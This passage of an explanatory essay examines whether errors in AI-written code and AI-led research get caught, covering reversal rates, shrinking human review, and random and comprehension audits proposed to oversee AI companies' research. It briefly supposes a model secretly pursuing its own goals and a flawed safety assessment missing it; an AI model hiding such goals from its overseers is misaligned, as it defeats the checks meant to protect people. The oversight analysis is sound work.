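The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. Yet the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. This is reasonable, because programmers would probably have reversed more of the extra code if it had often broken the product.

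A reversal, however, records an error only if somebody notices the problem, traces it to a particular change and undoes that change instead of fixing it. The researchers estimate that at the level of AI use in April 2026, each developer made 1.8 times as many pull requests as before, including 1.4 times as many reversals and 2.6 times as many bug fixes. They cannot tell whether the extra fixes corrected old faults or new ones. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix to the same project than a new feature, but the researchers call this only suggestive.

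Rapid growth can also make the reversal rate look too low. The company's pull requests increased by an average of about 9% a month. If programmers typically reversed faulty changes three months after making them, the calculation would divide reversals from an older, smaller batch by the size of the current, larger one, making the rate look about a fifth lower than it really was. Most reversals probably happen sooner, so the distortion is likely to be smaller. But faults that take years to matter, such as code that is hard to maintain, may not appear in the figures at all.

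The decline in human attention extends beyond one company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined public software projects from 224 organisations that develop AI. By June 2026, human reviewers made 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had made on changes in early 2024, before AI agents were common. On changes with no detected AI use, the figure was 46%. Longer changes may need fewer comments per line, so comments per line are a rough measure of care.

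Much of the extra code also never reaches the people who could find its faults. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, comparing those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Using all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 180%. The number of projects developers worked on rose by 50%, and releases by only 30%. The researchers attribute the gap to stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing code and preparing a release.

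These figures do not measure errors, but they are relevant to how well later use can expose them. If each release contains as many commits as before, more than half of all commits are never released. If all the extra commits are released instead, each release contains more than twice as many changes as before, so a failure has more possible causes.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any. A growing share of new apps failed to attract even a modest audience. The data cannot show whether these apps were poor or people had not discovered them yet, but in either case users cannot expose faults in apps they don't use.

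Use usually reveals errors less clearly in research than in software. A false finding about a drug's long-term side effects may take years to cause visible harm, and even then a doctor may blame the patient's illness. Researchers also cannot undo a finding the way programmers undo a change, because other papers have already built on it. Low reversal rates at a software company are therefore poor evidence that later use would catch errors in medicine or psychology. Computational research is more like software, particularly when authors share their code and data.

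### Research led by AI inside laboratories

Anthropic estimates, using ratings from its own models, that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. According to Bodkin and colleagues, "leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a broad request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the work. They point out that the person can do all three without understanding the work.

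People are also reading less of the code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude was writing a large share of the company's code by May 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes human code review as the new bottleneck at Anthropic. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

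If findings stay inside a company, outsiders cannot test them through use. The later users are colleagues and often other copies of the same model, so few of the uses are independent. But a company can trace failures more easily than science at large can, because it can record which results each project relied on.

How much later use helps also depends on what the research is for. Carlsmith notes that when research meant to make models more capable contains a mistake, a training run may fail and the company can try again. If a mistake in safety research leads the company to believe that a dangerous model is safe, it may not get another chance. A company that relied on later use would therefore catch errors more reliably in capabilities research than in safety research.

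Bowkis and colleagues focus on the final safety assessment, which has to combine many pieces of research to estimate the chance that a new model is secretly pursuing its own goals. Suppose ten papers each conclude that the model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If they all depend on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, that chance rises to 20%. Deploying the model might reveal the mistake, but the assessment was supposed to inform the decision to deploy.

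Carlsmith replies that much alignment research can get feedback before anyone deploys a dangerous model, because researchers can run quick experiments on existing models and use questions with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving AI agents research problems that people solved after the agents' training data ended, and Carlsmith proposes similar tests. Evaluators can then score the work at once instead of waiting years for later use to test it. But good performance on solved problems may not carry over to questions that nobody can yet answer.

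Companies could also learn from past failures. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal by Chan and colleagues that companies track how many defects they find, how serious each one is and how long it took to discover. Those records would help estimate how likely a defect is to be discovered, but they would omit defects that nobody found and would come only after the damage was done.

### Random audits

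The main alternative to waiting is a random audit, in which people closely check randomly chosen findings, whether or not anyone has used them. If an audit of 300 findings turns up no errors, the error rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. If 1% of findings were false, the chance of drawing 300 sound ones in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

The number of audits needed hardly increases as research output grows. A sample of 300 with no errors gives about the same assurance for 10,000 findings as for 10 million. But auditors need a new sample when a new model takes over the research, because its error rate may be different.

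An audit that finds no errors does not show which of the unaudited findings are wrong. With an error rate just under 1%, 100,000 findings would include almost 1,000 errors, and 300 clean audits would identify none of them. Someone deciding whether to use a particular finding learns from the audits only that its source is usually right.

Random audits can also miss rare but grave errors. If one finding in 10,000 could lead to a disaster, a random sample of 300 has about a 97% chance of missing every such finding. Auditors would need about 30,000 clean audits to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000. They could check high-stakes findings more often, but only if they can recognise them in advance.

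The 1% limit also assumes that auditors notice every error in the findings they check. The table shows what happens if they miss some.

| Share of errors that auditors catch | Upper limit on the error rate after 300 clean audits | Clean audits needed for a limit of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% | 300 |
| 60% | 1.7% | 500 |
| 30% | 3.3% | 1,000 |

Reviewers in the *BMJ* trials caught about 30% of major errors, and the AI checker that Bianchi and colleagues tested caught 60% of planted ones. Auditors can estimate their own catch rate by planting errors, but that estimate is reliable only if real errors are about as easy to spot as planted ones. More audits will not expose the kinds of error that auditors cannot recognise.

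Auditing to measure the error rate takes far less work than auditing to deter errors. Suppose the chance that an error is discovered has fallen from 39% to 4.9%, and auditors catch 60% of the errors in the findings they check. They would have to audit about 60% of all findings to bring the chance back to 39%. An organisation that audits only a small sample therefore has to attach serious consequences to each failure if it wants to deter errors.

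Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors choose pieces of an AI company's research, some at random, and question the people responsible, who would have to explain the work without help from AI. If they could not, the company would pause any release that depended on it. After repeated failures, their whole unit would lose its authority to release anything until it had fixed the problem. If 10% of a unit's work would fail an audit, 22 random audits would have a 90% chance of including at least one failure. If 5% would fail, it would take 45 audits to have the same chance.

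These audits test whether people understand the research, so a team that can clearly explain a badly designed experiment could still pass. But people who understand their work are more likely to notice an AI system's mistakes, and people who expect an audit have a reason to read what they approve.

Nobody has yet tried the system at a leading AI company. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a three-month pilot with 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time, or about 45 hours per audit, and 150 hours of staff time. If checking a finding for correctness took as long as an audit, a sample of 300 findings would require about 13,600 hours, or roughly a year's work for a team of eight.
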